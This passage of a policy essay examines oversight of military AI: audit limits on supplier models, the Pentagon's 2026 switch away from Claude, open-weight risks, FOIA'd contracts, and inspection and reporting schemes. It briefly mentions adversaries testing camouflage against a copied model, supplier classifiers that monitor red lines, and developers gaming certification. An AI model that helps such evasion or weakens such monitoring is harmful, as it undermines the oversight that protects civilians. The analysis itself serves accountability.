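An armed force may still be unable to audit software that belongs to a supplier, a problem that *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* calls "audit asymmetry". Officers who can see only the supplier's documentation and the model's answers may never learn why the model refused a request or changed an answer. The supplier can also withdraw the model or update it, which may change its errors. Marijan adds that developers can game their own certification. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty* proposes that the state own the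 logs, the rules and the final approval, treat every model as a replaceable part, and keep the right to stay on a version it has tested. Nobody has tried this design in an experiment, but it suggests that buyers could usefully check whether a mission could continue if one supplier withdrew.

The Pentagon faced that test in 2026, when it removed Claude over a contract dispute with Anthropic. Until then, Claude had been the only large language model publicly known to run on the Pentagon's classified networks. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to Palantir said that installing a new model was simple. Lauren Kahn, whose research on automation bias was discussed earlier, worried more about the users, who had learned Claude's typical mistakes and might keep checking for those while the replacement made different ones.

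Users were also reluctant to switch. *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (Obis, 2026) reports that people across the government widely considered Anthropic's tools better than its competitors'. The Pentagon missed its own deadline at the end of August. According to a BBC report in Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, the Pentagon was still using Claude in operations against Iran a week before an official said it had stopped. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that a spokesperson confirmed the use had ended.

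Such a switch could cause reviewers to miss many more errors, even if the new model is just as accurate. Suppose each model makes 100 errors, and reviewers catch 80 of the familiar model's errors but only 50 of the new one's. The switch would raise the number of missed errors from 20 to 50. Running both models side by side for a month would give reviewers time to learn where the new one fails.

Pentagon officials concluded from the dispute that they needed more suppliers. By May, eight companies had agreed to put their AI on classified networks, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The department's technology chief, Emil Michael, called it "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". US Cyber Command is building infrastructure to switch between models from any company or country. Its chief AI officer told Axios that operators might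 even want an open Chinese model (*How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook*, 2026).

Having several suppliers makes it easier to leave one. But eight closed models are no easier to inspect than one, and reviewers have to learn the typical errors of all eight.

### What open code and open weights reveal

Source code is the instructions that programmers write. A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that it learned in training and that determine how it responds. When a developer releases the weights, anyone can download the model, modify it and run it on their own machines. The developer often keeps the training data private.

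With a targeting program's source code, outsiders could check whether the screen shows how old a note is, or whether rejecting a target takes more steps than approving one, but not how well the program's model recognises trucks. With the model's weights as well, they could test it on 1,000 pictures of trucks and school buses and count its mistakes. They would learn very little from just reading the weights, because the numbers don't correspond to rules a person can follow.

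Neither release would include the classified data, the users' requests or what the users did with the answers. Either might also leave out the settings, and an army could set the same public model to flag vehicles at 95% confidence or at 60%. If the Pentagon had published all of Maven's code and weights before the war with Iran, outsiders still couldn't have learned from them that a target database listed the Minab school as part of a naval base.

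The model the military uses may also differ from the public one. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* describes discussions in March 2026 about training military versions on material such as surveillance reports. Tests of the public version would then be less reliable for predicting how the military version behaves.

Armed forces gain the most from open weights. They can test a model in detail, adapt it and run it without an outside connection, and the developer can't change or withdraw a copy they already hold. McSpadden (2026), a retired US Air Force intelligence officer, makes this case in an opinion piece, but would keep closed models for some work on sensitive intelligence sources, advanced weapons and strategic planning. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* describes possible benefits for security, unusual uses and competition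 between suppliers, but calls its reasons preliminary.

Open models are already entering military systems. A source told the Los Angeles Times that Nvidia's agreement with the Pentagon covers its Nemotron models, which developers use to build AI agents (*Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon*, 2026). Palantir is bringing Nemotron models into government systems that have no connection to unsecured networks, according to NVIDIA's *Open Models, Closed Environments*. OpenAI's open-weight models have also attracted American forces and contractors who want AI that works offline, according to CSET's *OpenAI's Open-Weight Models Are Coming to the US Military* (2025).

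The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reports dozens of Chinese military procurement documents over six months in 2025 for tools built on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* includes a notice for a cyber training system with "intelligent attack" functions. These documents are evidence of demand, but they don't establish that the models are choosing targets.

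Releasing weights helps adversaries as well as allies. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list two experimental command systems built on Meta's released Llama model, the American Defense Llama and the Chinese ChatBIT. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* considers it very likely that Chinese military intelligence uses models from Meta. An enemy with a copy of the model inside an army's truck-recognition software could also test camouflage patterns on a computer until one fooled the model.

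Chinese experts have similar worries about DeepSeek, including exposed code, manipulation and data leaks. Some also found that one compact version sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. An army is more likely to discover such a fault before combat if it can test the model freely.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says that open source improves safety and security, TechSpot reports. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter, argues that many researchers can look for weaknesses in open models, whereas closed models may fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. Many of its signatories, including Nvidia and Palantir, have a commercial interest in open models, but the argument is sound for faults in the model itself. The signatories also acknowledge that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard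 to trace or reverse.

That loss of control also removes one possible check on military use. OpenAI offers the Pentagon its models only through the cloud, with cleared staff involved and automatic classifiers to help verify that nobody crosses its red lines, such as using the models to direct autonomous weapons. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't* reports that the company says this allows independent verification. A supplier that checks its own customer risks losing the contract if it objects, but it can still see more than the developer of an open model running on a sealed military network, who cannot see how the model is used.

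Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect military demand to make civilian research less open, because governments that see a military advantage in new models may restrict publications or researchers' travel. Outsiders would then have fewer recent models to study and fewer experts free to discuss them.

### What courts and legislatures can force into view

The Intercept, a news site, had to sue under the US Freedom of Information Act to see the Pentagon's contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the lawsuit produced more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. The documents cover prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting" and show how closely the companies agreed to work with the military. They are not strike records, so they can't show whether a model helped choose a particular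 target.

In one of the released documents, the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates". *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a government lawyer confirmed this document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. OpenAI and the Pentagon say the document was a draft and that the final contract does not include that clause. But The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and none of the released documents was labeled a draft.

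Readers cannot settle this, but a congressional committee could demand the signed version, question officials under oath and, if necessary, propose a law against such clauses. In the warehouse case, a committee with access to the logs might find that nobody was required to recheck an agent's notes, and make that check mandatory. A law could also have required the kind of civilian-harm review that was never done for Minab.

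A committee can do this only if its staff have security clearances, understand the software and can choose which records to see. If the Pentagon picks the examples, the committee will probably see careful reviews.

Courts can act for individual victims. Human Rights Watch argues that states must be open about both the technology and how they use it to meet their duty to provide a remedy. Someone whose brother died in the repair shop can't contest a computer's note without knowing it existed. But American courts have often refused to judge foreigners' claims about military strikes abroad, so even a complete record might not get the family a hearing.

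### When outsiders check the official account

*AI-based targeting in armed conflict* (Guyot and Moyes of Article 36, 2026) calls on states to disclose which AI targeting functions they use and any harm that results. Company employees also want to know. In a spring 2026 letter, hundreds of Google workers warned that their technology could be used in harmful ways without their knowledge because the work is classified.

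Outsiders can sometimes uncover what a government has got wrong. After the 2021 drone strike in Kabul, the Pentagon said it had stopped an Islamic State attack. New York Times reporters used security-camera footage and interviews to trace the driver's day, and found that he was an aid worker who had been loading water containers. A week after their report, the Pentagon admitted its mistake, though it punished nobody. The publicity helped bring about the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams, but it didn't prevent cuts to their staff under a later government.

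Investigators of the Minab strike used satellite images, video of the missile and the school's website to reach conclusions without American records, while the military's inquiry was still unpublished. Such evidence is much better for establishing what a strike hit than why. Images can't show whether an officer had read the analyst's note, what was on a Maven user's screen, or whether a person or a computer proposed the target. Outsiders will therefore struggle to measure AI's part in a campaign, even if they count every strike.

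Public records can help identify military AI systems. *China's Military AI Wish List*, by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, examines thousands of Chinese military requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024, including plans for AI decision support and data fusion. But a request shows only what a military wanted to buy. In a report published in BusinessWorld, Reuters said it had reviewed hundreds of Chinese papers, patents and procurement records but could not establish whether developers had built all the products.

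### Secrecy, evasion and empty reassurance

The best argument for secrecy is that people change their behaviour when they learn how a system works. If an army announced that frequent changes of address raised a man's score, militants would try to stay in one place, and more of the software's errors would fall on displaced families, who can't avoid moving. Marijan adds that disclosing too much detail can help an enemy feed a system false data.

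These are good reasons to hide the signs a model looks for and the thresholds currently in use, but much weaker reasons to hide how many civilians died last year or what share of deliberately planted errors reviewers caught in a test. Some figures, such as the average review time, fall in between. An enemy rocket launcher crew could use that average to judge how soon they have to leave, but an army could publish it after the campaign.

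A government may also worry that its rivals won't disclose anything in return. Marijan notes that it is unclear whether even allies would share such information. This worry is a stronger objection to publishing technical details than to letting a country's own legislature see them.

Some disclosures reassure people without telling them much. A ministry could truthfully announce that a person had approved each of 10,000 strikes, even if every reviewer had only 20 seconds per name, like the clerk. Publishing the rejection rate would add little, since it can rise even as more wrong targets get through. A test result would be more informative. If reviewers caught 120 of 200 planted errors, readers would know that 40% had been missed and could ask what the ministry planned to do about it.

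Openness about how a system works can also mislead its users. Marijan cites Wood's concern that soldiers may expect fewer mistakes from an AI system simply because it provides explanations. Marijan also draws on Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, who ask whether the people supposed to provide oversight have the motivation, skills and connections to provide it. Publishing a 10,000-page log achieves little if nobody has the time and training to read it.

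### Inspectors, delays and confidential reports

Governments can choose a level of openness between complete secrecy and full publication. Under the New START treaty, the United States and Russia could each inspect the other's nuclear forces up to 18 times a year. They completed more than 300 inspections before the pandemic stopped them in 2020. The inspections never resumed, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Rivals can therefore let each other inspect very sensitive weapons, but only while both want the arrangement to continue.

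Software is harder to inspect than a missile because someone can change it the day after the inspection. Inspectors could record a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the model's file that almost certainly changes if the file does. By computing it again on a second visit, they could check whether the force had switched models. The fingerprint wouldn't cover the target database or the settings, which might change daily, so inspectors would also need to see the logs.

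Cleared inspectors from the same country face fewer political obstacles. They could pick 100 past target nominations at random, see what each reviewer saw and compare it with what the armed force knew. OpenAI's cleared staff can see some of this information, but they work for the supplier. Inspectors who reported to the legislature would have less reason to protect the contract, though they would still need the power to have a faulty system suspended.

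Some states already disclose arms transfers and numbers of nuclear delivery systems, which can build trust, but Marijan describes the reporting on arms transfers as inconsistent. A yearly report on military AI might give the numbers of AI nominations, rejections and known civilian deaths, along with the average review time. If a law specified these figures, a ministry couldn't leave out the embarrassing ones. Delaying publication would protect current operations. The report would come too late for the people in the repair shop, but legislators could use it before paying for the next version of the software.

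In 2015, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute suggested a more modest exchange, in which states would tell each other about their procedures for using weapons and the kind of human control involved. Diplomats could then compare policies, but they would still not know whether reviewers in a busy office followed the procedures.

Confidential reporting can work faster, because it relies on people who have already noticed a problem. NASA has run such a system for American aviation since 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers describe mistakes and hazards, NASA removes their names, and people who promptly report an accidental violation can avoid some penalties. NASA has received more than two million reports and used them to alert regulators and airlines to many hazards. Because people choose what to report, the reports can't show how common a mistake is, and they would miss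 errors nobody has noticed.

Targeting staff could have a similar office outside their chain of command. A confidential report from the analyst who noticed the changes at Minab would have helped only if the office had to respond to it and could keep the building off the target list until someone had looked at a new photograph.
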